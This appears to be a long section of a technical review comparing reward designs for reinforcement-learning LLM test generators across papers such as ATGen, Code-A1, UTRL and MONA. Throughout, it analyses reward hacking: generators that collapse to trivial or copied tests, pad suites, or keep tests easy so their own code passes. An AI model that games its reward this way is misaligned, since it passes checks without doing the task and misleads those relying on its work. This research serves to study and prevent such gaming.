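Li and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in *ATGen* (October 2025). Their generator reads a problem and one buggy program, then writes a single test meant to make the program fail. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 16,822 such pairs and evaluated them on 911 others. The reward gives equal weight to following the format, giving a correct expected output, and making the buggy program fail, which counts only if the expected output is correct.

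With this gate, a test that breaks the program can be the better choice even when the generator is less likely to get its output right. Suppose the accuracy and attack parts of the reward are each worth 1. A trivial test whose output the generator gets right 99% of the time receives an average of 0.99 from these two parts. An input that is certain to break the program receives 2 whenever the output is right, so it is the better choice as long as the generator gets the output right at least half the time. With an accuracy reward alone, the generator would have to get that output right more than 99% of the time.

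Training with this reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's output accuracy from 26.56% to 71.56%. Its *attack rate*, the share of all its tests that were valid and broke the program, rose from 14.37% to 34.02%. Accuracy grew proportionally more, so the share of valid tests that broke the program fell from about 54% to 48%. The model may have drifted slightly towards easier inputs despite the attack reward, or the untrained model may have got its outputs right mainly on problems where bugs were easy to expose.

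Li and colleagues then compared three mixtures of rewards. Their *input attack rate* is the share of inputs that would make the faulty program fail if paired with the correct output, so it corresponds to input kill with a single faulty program.

| Reward | Output accuracy (%) | Attack rate (%) | Input attack rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy plus input attack | 44.67 | 30.07 | 62.56 |
| Successful attacks only | 67.72 | 29.74 | 47.53 |
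| All three terms | 65.64 | 30.29 | 47.09 |

Rewarding the generator for revealing inputs, whether or not their outputs were correct, produced many more such inputs, but accuracy fell enough to leave the final attack rate about the same. Only 48% of the revealing inputs came with a correct output, compared with 63% when the generator was rewarded only for successful attacks. With 911 test pairs, a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from random sampling alone. The 15-point difference in input attack rate is far larger than that, while the differences in attack rate are far smaller.

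Rewarding only successful attacks produced the highest accuracy, even without a separate term for accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to the attack reward requiring a correct output, which teaches the generator to be cautious. The 2-point lead over the full mixture is too small to show that this reward is better. Still, a generator evidently doesn't need a separate reward for accuracy to become accurate, provided that its other rewards depend on correct outputs. The comparison didn't include an accuracy-only reward, so it doesn't show how one would have affected the choice of inputs.

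Changing the mixture barely affected the attack rate, so Li and colleagues changed the supply of buggy programs instead. During training, they had GPT-4o-mini attempt each problem several times and looked for an attempt that passed the generator's current test but failed the human-written tests. That program became the next target. The "adaptive" version used less compute because it did this only when the generator had already broken the original program. A trivial test is a poor response to such a target, because the target was chosen for passing a test the generator had already written.

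The adaptive version raised the 7-billion-parameter model's attack rate from 34.02% to 36.99% and its accuracy from 71.56% to 74.42%. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's attack rate by only 1 point, while replacing every buggy program in this way raised it by 2.4 points. These gains are modest relative to the sampling error, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. In a further experiment, letting the system make up to 30 attempts to find a harder program, instead of 10, increased the input attack rate from 47.96% to 49.94% but reduced accuracy from 74.09% to 70.69%.

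In one of their experiments, the generator seems to shift toward the easier part of its reward. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write subtly flawed programs on purpose, instead of collecting its natural mistakes. In the adaptive version, this lowered the attack rate from 36.22% to 32.71% but raised accuracy from 74.09% to 76.28%, the highest in that comparison. They suggest that the artificial bugs made the attack reward harder to earn, so the generator optimized for the accuracy reward instead. But in the version that replaced every program, artificial bugs lowered both the attack rate, from 34.57% to 30.73%, and accuracy, from 74.97% to 70.47%. The apparent shift occurred in only one of the two versions, and training on artificial bugs may simply prepare a generator poorly for natural ones.

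### Turning the weight on validity up and down

The closest thing to a direct test of a pure accuracy reward is an experiment by Wang and colleagues in *Code-A1* (March 2026). Their test generator's reward is a weighted average:

$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{validity} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{difficulty}$$

Validity is the share of tests that run, don't repeat one another and have the correct output. Difficulty is higher when the competing model's programs fail more of the new tests, compared with tests they failed earlier in training. At α = 1 the generator gets no reward for breaking programs, so its reward is nearly the same as NoKill. At α = 0 it gets no reward for correct outputs, but it can still get the difficulty reward because the system corrects wrong outputs.

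Wang and colleagues varied α for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters. Their combined score is the percentage of tests that are valid multiplied by the *mutation score* (the percentage of mutants that the valid tests detect), divided by 100. The untrained model scored 3.63. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning on example tests, without reinforcement learning, scored 4.35.

| Weight on validity (α) | Combined score | Reported behaviour |
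|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.94 | Unstable training, with hard tests found mostly by chance |
| 0.5 | 7.14 | Stable training |
| 1.0 | Plotted, with no figure given | Trivial tests |

The statement that the generator "converges to trivial tests" at α = 1 is the most direct report of the predicted failure in any of these experiments, but it has the least numerical detail. Wang and colleagues plot the scores for α = 1 without stating them in the text or in a table, and they don't say how many of the tests were trivial or how they judged this. Their training curves offer some indirect support, because the model that wrote the programs earned inflated rewards at α = 1, as one would expect if the tests had become too easy.

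Rewarding difficulty without validity (α = 0) achieved almost nothing, even though the system corrected the outputs. The generator scored 3.94, little better than the untrained model and worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. The gap between 3.94 and 7.14 is wide, but Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs and evaluated the generators on a tenth of a benchmark.

The balanced reward may itself have shifted the smallest generator towards easier tests. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, the share of valid tests rose from 14.76% to 27.05%, while the mutation score fell from 29.45% to 26.41%. The larger generators also produced more valid tests, but their mutation scores rose, from 36.29% to 49.56% at 3 billion parameters and from 50.85% to 53.14% at 7 billion. Wang and colleagues tried different values of α only on the smallest model, so the trivial tests at α = 1 might be partly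 due to its limited ability.

### Why an accuracy reward helped in one case and not in another

An experiment by Xu and colleagues agrees with the *Code-A1* result. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote both programs and tests. One version used only the first-stage reward, which is for valid tests, and the other used the full two-stage method. Both solved about 24% of the problems with a single attempt. Xu and colleagues then sampled 16 programs per problem and selected among them, first with one public test and then with the model's own tests as well. Adding the validity-only version's tests raised the success rate from 35.83% to 36.70%, while adding the two-stage version's tests raised it from 36.26% to 39.40%.

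The validity-only generator was clearly less useful in this experiment, while in Liang and colleagues' experiment the NoKill generators caught as many bugs as the others. Differences in accuracy could explain part of this. About 75% of Xu and colleagues' tests were valid by the end of the first stage, so better outputs could recover relatively few additional detections, and further progress had to come from better inputs. The NoKill generators got only 47% of their tests right, so they could still gain a lot from higher accuracy. This explanation doesn't fit *Code-A1*, however, where even the best 1.5-billion-parameter generator wrote only 27% valid tests.

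Training length fits all three results better. Liang and colleagues used four tasks per update, so their 50 updates covered about 200 tasks, less than half the training set. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 updates with 128 prompts each, or about 25,600 prompts, some for programs and some for tests. Wang and colleagues trained for 111 updates with 256 problems each, or about 28,400 problems. Xu's and Wang's groups both reported weak or trivial tests from a validity reward after more than a hundred times as many prompts as Liang's group used. The three groups also used different models and learning rates, so these counts don't measure how much each model changed. But the NoKill generators' inputs had already become less revealing after 50 updates, and if that continued after accuracy stopped improving, full kill would start to fall. Longer NoKill runs would test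 this.

A stronger model might gain less from choosing easier tests. Liang and colleagues gave their evaluation tasks to several larger models without training them. A model that a third-party service labelled GPT-5.6-sol wrote 76.20% valid tests and converted 95.80% of its opportunities into detections. It predicted the correct output for 23 of its 24 most revealing inputs. Size alone doesn't guarantee this, since Qwen3.6-27B converted 61.69% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 52.13%, and some of the services may have let their models reason before answering. When a generator predicts outputs this well, choosing revealing inputs lowers its accuracy almost not at all, so an accuracy reward would give it little reason to avoid them, but no reason to look for them.

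## How can a reward stop a generator from writing too few or too many tests?

An accuracy reward favours short suites, so a generator that can choose how many tests to write should end up writing very few. Lee and colleagues saw this happen when they trained one version of their generator with the plain share of valid tests as part of its reward. That version ended up writing only two or three basic tests, copied from the problem statement, even though the prompt asked for exactly 12 tests aimed at distinct corner cases.

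In their usual setting, validity carries only 15% of the reward's weight, and the share of faulty programs caught carries the other 85%. Even that small weight can favor writing too few tests. Suppose that 60% of the tests in a long suite are valid. Cutting the suite down to a few tests that are certain to be valid raises the validity part of the reward by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The total reward then rises as long as the share of faulty programs caught falls by less than about 7 percentage points.

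### Setting a minimum

Lee and colleagues prevented the collapse by changing the denominator. For a suite with V valid tests out of n, and a chosen minimum τ (tau), their validity reward is

$$R_{\text{valid}} = \frac{V}{\max(n, \tau)}$$

Dividing by at least τ counts every missing test as an invalid one. With τ = 4, the easy suite earns 0.25, the searching suite 0.75 and the padded suite 1.0. In a GRPO group of these three, the searching suite's advantage rises from -1.41 under the accuracy reward to 0.27, so training now reinforces that suite. Training reinforces the padded suite more, with an advantage of 1.07.

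Below τ, the formula works like a count reward, and above τ it works like the accuracy reward, so the best strategy is to write τ tests with the most predictable outputs. With the invented probabilities from earlier, T1 to T4 together earn 0.92 on average, while four one-element lists earn 0.99. Padding beyond τ no longer raises the reward, but valid extra tests don't lower it either.

The formula also doesn't penalize repetition, so four copies of [5] → 5 earn the full reward unless the software removes duplicates first. Lee and colleagues instruct the generator to avoid duplicates, but the same prompt included a request for 12 tests in the run that collapsed.

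### Fixing the number

A stricter rule sets both a minimum and a maximum. *Code-A1* (Wang et al.) requires exactly K tests per answer, with K = 5, and counts a repeated function call as invalid. According to the prompt in its appendix, the generator should write eight tests, but only the first few count, which suggests that the software scores only the first five. Under such a rule, extra tests at the end don't raise the reward, but a generator can still raise it by putting its surest tests first.

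Liang and colleagues combine two rules. Besides always dividing by five, after dropping repeated inputs, they give a small reward for writing the right number of different tests. If the response contains n tests, and m is the number of different inputs among them (counting no more than five), this score is

$$Q = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|n-5|}{5}\right)\cdot\min\left(\frac{m}{n},\ 1\right)$$

The first factor falls by 0.2 for every test too few or too many, and the second falls when tests repeat an input. A single test scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and five copies of one test also score 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Ten tests score 0, even if all are different. Extra tests lower the score slightly more than missing ones do. Four different tests score 0.8, but six score only 0.67, because the sixth lowers both factors.

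Q has a weight of 0.05 in the full reward, so the fixed slots are the main deterrent to short suites. Q matters more for long suites. A suite of ten valid tests scores 0.05 less than a suite of five, and GRPO can magnify that gap when the suites in a group are otherwise equal.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used a simpler formula. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, to write ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Part of the reward for the tests was

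$$R_{\text{number}} = 1 - 0.1\,|n - 10|$$

so 9 or 11 tests earned 0.9. The software also discarded any tests after the tenth. The researchers write that the model satisfied this term almost immediately and that it had little effect on training.

This table shows how five test suites for the largest-number task score under the rules. The "five slots" column gives the share of valid tests under Liang and colleagues' rule, and the first column of scores applies when the software doesn't remove duplicates.

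| Suite | Minimum, τ = 4 | Five slots | Q | *MONA*'s number reward | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: [5] → 5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 of 3 |
| The same test five times | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Padded: [1] → 1 to [10] → 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Five easy tests: [1] → 1 to [5] → 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Searching: T2 to T5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 of 3 |

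The searching suite never gets the highest score. Adding a fifth test or correcting T5 would help, but the suite could then only tie with the five easy tests.

Requiring a set number of tests can also encourage guessing. In *MONA*, a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash gave each test 1 point if both its input and its output were right and 0.3 if only one was, and the average was added to the reward for the number of tests. If one of ten required tests has a wrong output, the average is 0.93, and the full number reward of 1 brings the total to 1.93. If the generator leaves that test out, the average rises to 1.0 but the number reward falls to 0.9, for a total of 1.90. The generator therefore gets more reward for keeping a doubtful test. The same happens below τ in Lee and colleagues' formula, where a guess can only raise the score.

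### Blocking copied examples

The generator that collapsed in Lee and colleagues' experiment copied its tests from the problem statement. Xu and colleagues have a rule against this. If E is the set of example tests in the statement, the reward in their first training stage is

$$R(x,y) = 1 \text{ if } \text{Valid}(x,y)=1 \text{ and } (x,y)\notin E, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The second stage keeps the filter.

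Near copies still get through. If the statement contains the example [1, 3, 2] → 3, the generator can write [1, 3, 2, 0] → 3. Adding a zero doesn't change the answer, so this takes hardly more work than copying. The new test also catches only program C, which the example already caught.

A stricter filter could reject anything that resembles an example, but it would also reject useful tests. Swapping the last two numbers of the same example gives [1, 2, 3] → 3, which is T3, the only one of the five original tests that validly catches program B. Similarity between inputs is a poor guide to whether they reveal the same bugs. Liang and colleagues avoid judging similarity by removing the examples from the prompt, though the generator then loses any information the examples contain about the task.

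### How many tests should a reward ask for?

The largest-number task needs at least two tests. Program B fails only when the largest number comes last and appears nowhere else in a list of several numbers, while program C fails only when the last number isn't the largest. No list meets both conditions, so a generator limited to one test must miss a bug. Two tests are enough, because T3 catches B and T4 catches A and C. If the rule requires five, the other three catch no more bugs, and the validity reward favours making them easy.

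The number of faulty programs is a poor guide to how many tests are needed. Liang and colleagues note that one input can expose several programs, while another program may pass all five tests. More tests could catch more bugs, but they also take more computing time. Each test in their training runs on 5 to 8 reference programs and up to 19 faulty ones, so scoring a suite of five tests can take up to 135 program runs, and a suite of 12 would take up to 324.

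If τ is too low, a generator may reach it just by copying the examples. Xu and colleagues report an average of about 2.6 public tests per problem in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. With τ = 3, a suite of three copied examples would earn a full validity score, so the minimum would not discourage the behaviour that Lee and colleagues saw.

Setting τ too high can instead make the validity reward equivalent to the count reward. When every suite in a group has fewer than τ tests, the validity reward is the number of valid tests divided by a constant, which doesn't change GRPO's advantages. With τ = 12, the value Lee and colleagues used, the easy, searching and padded suites get the same advantages as under the count reward, so training would again push the model away from the searching suite, which has only four tests. This effect should fade once the generator regularly writes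 12 tests.

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by having the generator write one test per answer. The software then decides how many tests to collect by choosing how often to call the generator, and the generator can't change its reward by writing more or fewer. They measured what additional tests were worth for program selection. With 16 programs per problem and no public tests, their 7-billion-parameter model had these success rates on TACO, a collection of competition problems:

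| Generated tests in total | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 24.09 |
| 16 | 35.35 |
| 32 | 36.09 |
| 64 | 36.43 |

Using 16 tests to choose among 16 programs brought a gain of 11 points, and the next 48 tests added only about 1. This suggests that choosing better tests matters more than asking for many. It doesn't give the right K for a suite written in one answer, because these tests came from separate calls that each included one of the candidate programs. When tests are written in separate calls, the generator doesn't have its earlier tests as input, so it may produce the same test twice.

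None of these groups compared different values of τ or K during training. Lee and colleagues name the fixed suite size as a limitation and suggest that future methods adapt it to the complexity of the task. This would require either a way to estimate how many tests a task needs before the generator writes them, or a reward that stops increasing when further tests catch nothing new.

### Which shortcuts remain

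Size rules can remove the incentive to submit a single easy test or to pad a suite without limit. Further checks remove exact duplicates and exact copies of the examples. But a suite with the required number of tests still earns full marks if they are all different but easy, because none of these rules involves running the tests on a faulty program.

Training results support this. Wang and colleagues reported trivial tests when they rewarded only validity, even though they fixed the number of tests and excluded repeated calls. In *MONA*, ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but too simple, even though the model was rewarded for writing ten. The model also had an incentive to keep the tests simple because its own program had to pass them.

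There is less evidence that the rules remove the other shortcuts. Only Lee and colleagues trained a generator with and without its size rule. They plot the number of tests and the share that were valid, but they don't report how well the collapsed generator's tests selected programs. Liang and colleagues kept Q in all three of their rewards, Wang and colleagues didn't vary K, and Xu and colleagues didn't train a version without the copy filter. These last three generators might have behaved just as well without the rules.

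Different inputs can also test the same behaviour, even when the tests are good. *Code-A1* gives the example of a program that must find all the different triplets in a list that add up to a target. The candidate program could return the same triplet more than once, a bug that the human-written tests missed. After training, the generator wrote eight tests for it, including the lists [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], [-4, 2, 2, 2, 2] and [-6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3], each with a target of 0. The second list doubles every number in the first, and the third follows the same pattern with one more repetition. One of these tests would have been enough to expose the bug, but all three pass a check for repeated calls, and comparing their text won't reveal that they are redundant. If only five tests count, each redundant one takes a slot that could have gone to a test for a different bug.

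## Does paying for caught bugs remove the incentive to write easy tests?

A *detection reward* scores a test suite by the share of faulty programs that its valid tests catch. On the largest-number task, it gives the searching suite 1 and the easy and padded suites 0, so a generator can no longer earn the full reward with easy tests. This holds only if the faulty programs used in training have bugs that easy tests miss and the reference solution is correct.

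### Counting the programs a suite catches

Lee and colleagues' method, UTRL, requires programming tasks with a reference solution, but it doesn't require existing tests.

1. It runs every test on the reference solution and discards the tests that the reference fails.
2. It takes M programs that a coding model has written for the same task.
3. It runs the remaining tests on these programs and counts a program as detected if it fails at least one of them.
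4. It divides the number of detected programs by M.

In Lee and colleagues' illustration, three of five tests are valid. Four of the six sampled programs fail at least one of those three, so the reward is 4/6, or 0.667. With B(j, k) equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, as before, the reward is

$$R_{\text{detect}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[1-\prod_{k\ \text{valid}} B(j,k)\right]$$

The product is 1 only if program j passes every valid test. A program counts once no matter how many tests catch it, so repeating a successful test adds no reward.

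The formula printed in the paper is different. In both the preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference, the term for each sampled program C is

$$1-\prod_{T}\bigl(1-\text{Pass}(C,T)\bigr)^{\text{Pass}(C^*,T)}$$

where C* is the reference solution and Pass is 1 when a program passes a test. The exponent correctly removes invalid tests, because anything to the power of 0 counts as 1. But a program that passes a valid test makes 1 - Pass equal to 0, which makes the whole product 0 and counts the program as detected. Taken literally, the formula would give the easy suite a perfect score, since all three faulty programs pass [5] → 5. Replacing 1 - Pass with Pass fixes it. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text and the illustration both describe the correct rule. The reward also fell when Lee and colleagues improved the coding model, whereas the printed formula would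 tend to rise as programs pass more tests.

The full reward mixes detection with the validity reward from the previous section, the one that divides by at least τ:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{detect}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{valid}}$$

Lee and colleagues used λ = 0.85, τ = 12 and M = 8. This is how the three suites score against programs A, B and C, first with equal weights and τ = 4, then with Lee and colleagues' weights and τ.

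| Suite | Detection | Validity (τ = 4) | Equal weights, τ = 4 | λ = 0.85, τ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.013 |
| Padded | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Searching | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.888 |

The searching suite now comes first under both settings. In a GRPO group of these three suites, the values in the last column give advantages of about -0.85, -0.56 and 1.40, so training reinforces only the searching suite.

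The weights also determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a generator has written 12 tests and could replace an easy one, valid 99% of the time, with a harder one that would catch a program the others miss. Detecting one more program adds 0.85/8, or about 0.106, to the reward, while one more valid test adds only 0.15/12, or 0.0125. The replacement raises the expected reward if the generator has more than about a 10% chance of getting the harder test's output right. Under the accuracy reward, that chance would have to exceed 99%.

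### How well UTRL worked

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 15,249 tasks from TACO. They then ran the program-selection experiment described earlier, using tests from several models to choose one of 32 programs for each of 945 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the chosen program was correct.

| Test writer | Programs by Qwen3-8B | Programs by Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8 | 13.4 |
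| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, UTRL | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| The benchmark's own tests | 20.3 | 24.2 |

UTRL did better than the supervised version without using the dataset's existing tests, which the supervised version learned from. Its lead over GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025, is not much larger than the standard error of about 1.2 points, although it appeared with all four coding models that Lee and colleagues tried. They also ranked 128 programs per task by the generated tests and by the benchmark's tests, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. UTRL had no lead over GPT-4.1 on this measure. The correlation was 0.794 for the 4-billion-parameter model trained with UTRL, 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.566 for the supervised version.

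They also compared UTRL with CURE, which learns from existing tests instead of a reference solution. Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used about 4,500 tasks. UTRL's tests selected a correct program from Qwen3-8B's attempts for 14.1% of tasks, compared with 9.7% for CURE's. Besides using a different reward, CURE also trains its model to write programs and produces tests one at a time, while UTRL trains a generator to write a whole suite.

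None of these comparisons shows how much the detection term itself contributed. To measure this, Lee and colleagues trained three generators with different values of λ for 50 updates each.

| Weight on detection (λ) | Valid tests (%) | Correct selections, programs by Qwen3-4B (%) | Correct selections, programs by Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| 0.85 | 57.2 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
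| 1 | 49.7 | 12.3 | 11.5 |

With λ = 0, the generator gets no reward for catching bugs, but its tests still selected programs far better than the untrained model's tests, which scored 9.8%. Adding the detection reward raised the score by only 0.7 points for one set of programs and 1.3 for the other, about the size of the sampling error. So most of the early gain came without a reward for detection, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment, which also stopped its NoKill runs after 50 updates.

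The result for λ = 1 shows why rewarding detection alone is not enough. The software discards invalid tests before counting detections, so the generator isn't penalized for a wrong output and only misses a chance to earn reward. It can fill a suite with guesses and collect the reward for whichever ones turn out to be valid. At this setting, about half the tests were wrong. Wrong tests don't lower the training reward, but people who use the tests later have no reference solution to filter them out.

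### Training the coding model as well

The programs in UTRL come from a coding model, so Lee and colleagues could make the bugs harder to catch by improving that model. They trained the test generator for 50 updates, then the coder for 330 updates to pass the generated tests, and then the generator for another 170 updates against the improved coder.

In the first round, the detection reward rose by only about 0.02 before levelling off at 0.626. It dropped to 0.375 against the improved coder, and further training raised it to 0.447. A third round added little. The final reward is lower than the first, but the two can't be compared directly because they were measured against different programs.

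Part of the drop must have come from the coder writing more correct programs, which no valid test can reject. But the improved coder solved only 15.3% of the evaluation tasks in a single attempt, so a perfect test suite could still have scored about 0.85. Correct programs therefore explain at most 0.15 of the 0.25 drop, so the remaining bugs must have become harder to catch.

The second round's tests also selected programs better than the first round's for all four coding models. The harder bugs may not fully explain this improvement, because the second round also ran for more than three times as many updates, at five times the learning rate. Continuing training against the old coder with these settings would separate the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report doing this. The coder also improved. It scored 15.3%, compared with 15.9% for a coder trained on the benchmark's own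 tests and less than 12% for one trained on tests from GPT-4o, which didn't change as the coder improved.

### When success is too rare to learn from

The detection reward in UTRL gives partial credit for catching some of the faulty programs. A stricter reward is 1 if a single test is valid and catches a given faulty program, and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly ever earned this stricter reward at first.

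If a generator succeeds 1% of the time, about 85% of GRPO groups of 16 contain no success, so the generator learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues' two-stage method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), therefore begins with a reward for validity alone. In the notation used earlier, with P as the faulty program, the two rewards are

$$R_1 = \text{Valid}(x,y) \qquad\qquad R_2 = \text{Detect}(P,x,y)$$

Both rewards are 0 if the generator copied the test from the task description. R₂ also rewards the test if P crashes or times out, as long as the reference solution gives the expected answer.

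One model writes both the programs and the tests, and each request for a test includes one of the model's recent programs. Under R₁, that program only has to run. Training switches to R₂ when about 75% of the generated tests are valid, which took 200 updates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The software then empties its store of programs and adds only new ones that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests.

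Xu and colleagues compared TCS with a supervised version trained on examples from a 32-billion-parameter model, including tests that had caught faulty programs. They measured the percentage of TACO problems each version solved with one attempt, and with 16 attempts when 16 generated tests were used to choose among them.

| Model | Training | One attempt | Chosen by its own tests | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
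| 1.5 billion | None | 5.63 | 5.78 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 billion | Supervised | 9.43 | 15.12 | 5.69 |
| 1.5 billion | TCS | 12.31 | 20.52 | 8.21 |
| 7 billion | None | 14.36 | 18.67 | 4.31 |
| 7 billion | Supervised | 18.92 | 27.32 | 8.40 |
| 7 billion | TCS | 24.09 | 35.35 | 11.26 |

A larger gain can come from better programs as well as better tests, because better programs give the tests more correct answers to find. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues separated these two effects with the smaller model. Selection added 0.76 points when they trained the model only to write programs and 7.50 points when they trained it only to write tests. So training a model to write programs with reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make it a good tester.

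The appendix also extends the earlier comparison of R₁ alone with the full method to smaller numbers of programs. The table shows how much the 7-billion-parameter model's own tests add after a public test has filtered the programs.

| Programs to choose from | Gain with R₁ only (points) | Gain with both stages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | -0.21 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 3.14 |

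With more programs to choose from, more wrong ones pass the public test, and catching them requires a revealing test. This comparison is better evidence for a detection reward than UTRL's comparison of weights, though Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

They explain the two stages with the bound on best-of-N selection given earlier, in which α is the probability that a test is invalid and δ the probability that it is valid and catches the hardest wrong program. The proof compares the scores of a correct program and a wrong one. A test puts the correct program one point further ahead if it is valid and catches the wrong one, which happens with probability at least δ. It can put the wrong program ahead only if the test is invalid, which happens with probability α. After K tests, the correct program's expected lead is therefore at least

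$$K(\delta-\alpha)$$

If the tests are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this lead disappears by chance. Summing that probability over at most N - 1 wrong programs gives the bound. The first stage is meant to lower α and the second to raise δ.

The argument requires δ > α, because otherwise the expected lead could be zero or negative. When 25% of tests are invalid, as at the switch between stages, δ must exceed 0.25, so more than a third of the valid tests must catch the hardest wrong program. This requirement is pessimistic because it assumes that the wrong program passes every invalid test. In practice, a wrong program rarely returns the exact wrong answer that an invalid test requires.

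The bound is also too loose to explain the results in the table. With 16 programs and 16 tests, it is above 100% unless δ exceeds α by at least 0.58. The evidence that selection works at this scale comes from the experiments.

### When one invalid test spoils the suite

Another way to deal with rare successes is to start with a generator that sometimes succeeds. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) first trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on successful examples from Qwen3-32B, then used reinforcement learning. The generator reads a task and a faulty program and writes a *test harness*, a small program that produces inputs and checks the outputs. For the largest-number task, a harness could generate random lists and, without predicting the answer itself, check that the program's answer is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

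The reward depends on how the reference solution and the faulty program do on the whole harness:

- It is 1 if the reference passes and the faulty program fails.
- It is 0.1 if the harness doesn't earn 1 but at least one input makes the two programs return different outputs, and no input crashes the reference.
- It is 0 otherwise.

The 0.1 gives the generator some credit for finding a revealing input when its check is wrong or too weak. An empty check, which accepts every output, can therefore earn at most 0.1. To compare harnesses with ordinary tests, Liu and colleagues also trained a generator of input-output pairs with the same reward. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter generators correctly exposed a faulty program. The "familiar" programs came from a model that had also supplied training bugs, and the "new" ones came from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

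| Faulty programs | Pairs, before RL (%) | Pairs, after RL (%) | Harness, before RL (%) | Harness, after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, familiar | 42.9 | 65.1 | 42.1 | 69.9 |
| Codeforces, familiar | 59.5 | 72.2 | 46.0 | 74.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, new | 17.3 | 33.3 | 16.3 | 37.2 |
| Codeforces, new | 23.1 | 32.4 | 25.3 | 37.9 |

Reinforcement learning with this reward improved both kinds of generator on all four sets. The advantage of harnesses is less certain, because each set has only 76 to 100 programs and the two kinds differ by 2 to 6 points after training. Liu and colleagues didn't train a generator for validity alone, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding caught bugs.

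Unlike UTRL's reward, this one requires the reference to pass every test, so a single wrong output prevents a response from earning 1. The searching suite would earn 0.1 against any of the three faulty programs because of T5, but would earn 1 without it.

A longer suite has more chances to catch a bug, but also more chances to contain a mistake. Suppose that each test is valid 90% of the time and that half of the valid tests catch the faulty program. If the tests are independent, a suite of n tests earns 1 with probability

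$$0.9^n - 0.45^n$$

The first term is the chance that all the tests are valid, and the second removes the cases where they are all valid but catch nothing. The result is 45% for one test, 64% for three and 35% for ten. Writing three tests is the best strategy in this example. If the software merely discarded invalid tests, as in UTRL, a longer suite would always have a better chance.

Liu and colleagues' generators wrote fewer tests as training went on. The one that wrote input-output pairs could submit up to 20 but averaged 1.96 by the end. These weren't the trivial tests that an accuracy reward favours, because a suite earns no reward unless it catches a bug. Short suites suit debugging better than best-of-N selection, which tolerates occasional mistakes. When they used five pairs per program instead of one to choose among eight programs by Qwen3-32B, the success rate rose from 65.98% to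 68.04%. With harnesses, it rose from 68.33% to 72.14%.

### Which easy tests still pay

An easy test still earns a detection reward for any program that fails it. UTRL counts a program as failing if it doesn't compile, crashes or takes longer than 10 seconds. If we add a fourth program, D, that doesn't compile, the test [5] → 5 "detects" it, and the easy suite's detection score rises from 0 to 0.25. If the coding model wrote only programs like D, one trivial test would earn the full detection reward. In UTRL's first round, the untrained generator had a detection reward of about 0.6, which suggests that many of the sampled programs were easy to catch.

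The choice of faulty programs can remove the incentive to write easy tests. Xu and colleagues leave out programs with syntax errors. Liu and colleagues use only faulty programs that pass the example tests in the task description, so a generator gains nothing by copying those examples, even without a rule against it. If several programs qualify for a task, they keep the two that pass the most tests. Li and colleagues update the programs during training, looking for ones that pass the generator's current test.

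UTRL also rewards its generator for easy tests when the coding model is too good. If the model solves a task 90% of the time, all eight of its programs are correct in about 43% of cases. No valid test can then detect any of them, so every suite gets a detection score of 0 and the validity term determines which suites GRPO reinforces.

Even with a good mixture of programs, the generator earns detection reward only for bugs in the sample. If all eight sampled programs make program C's mistake and return the last element, T2 earns the full detection reward, and T3, the only valid test that catches program B, adds nothing. Further tests also add nothing to the detection reward once a suite has caught every program in the sample. T3 and T4 together catch A, B and C, so if τ is 12, the other ten tests affect only the validity reward, and the generator does best by making them easy. These easy tests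 do little harm themselves, but they take places that could have gone to tests for bugs missing from the sample. Liang and colleagues likewise note that their fixed collection of wrong programs does not measure all possible defects.

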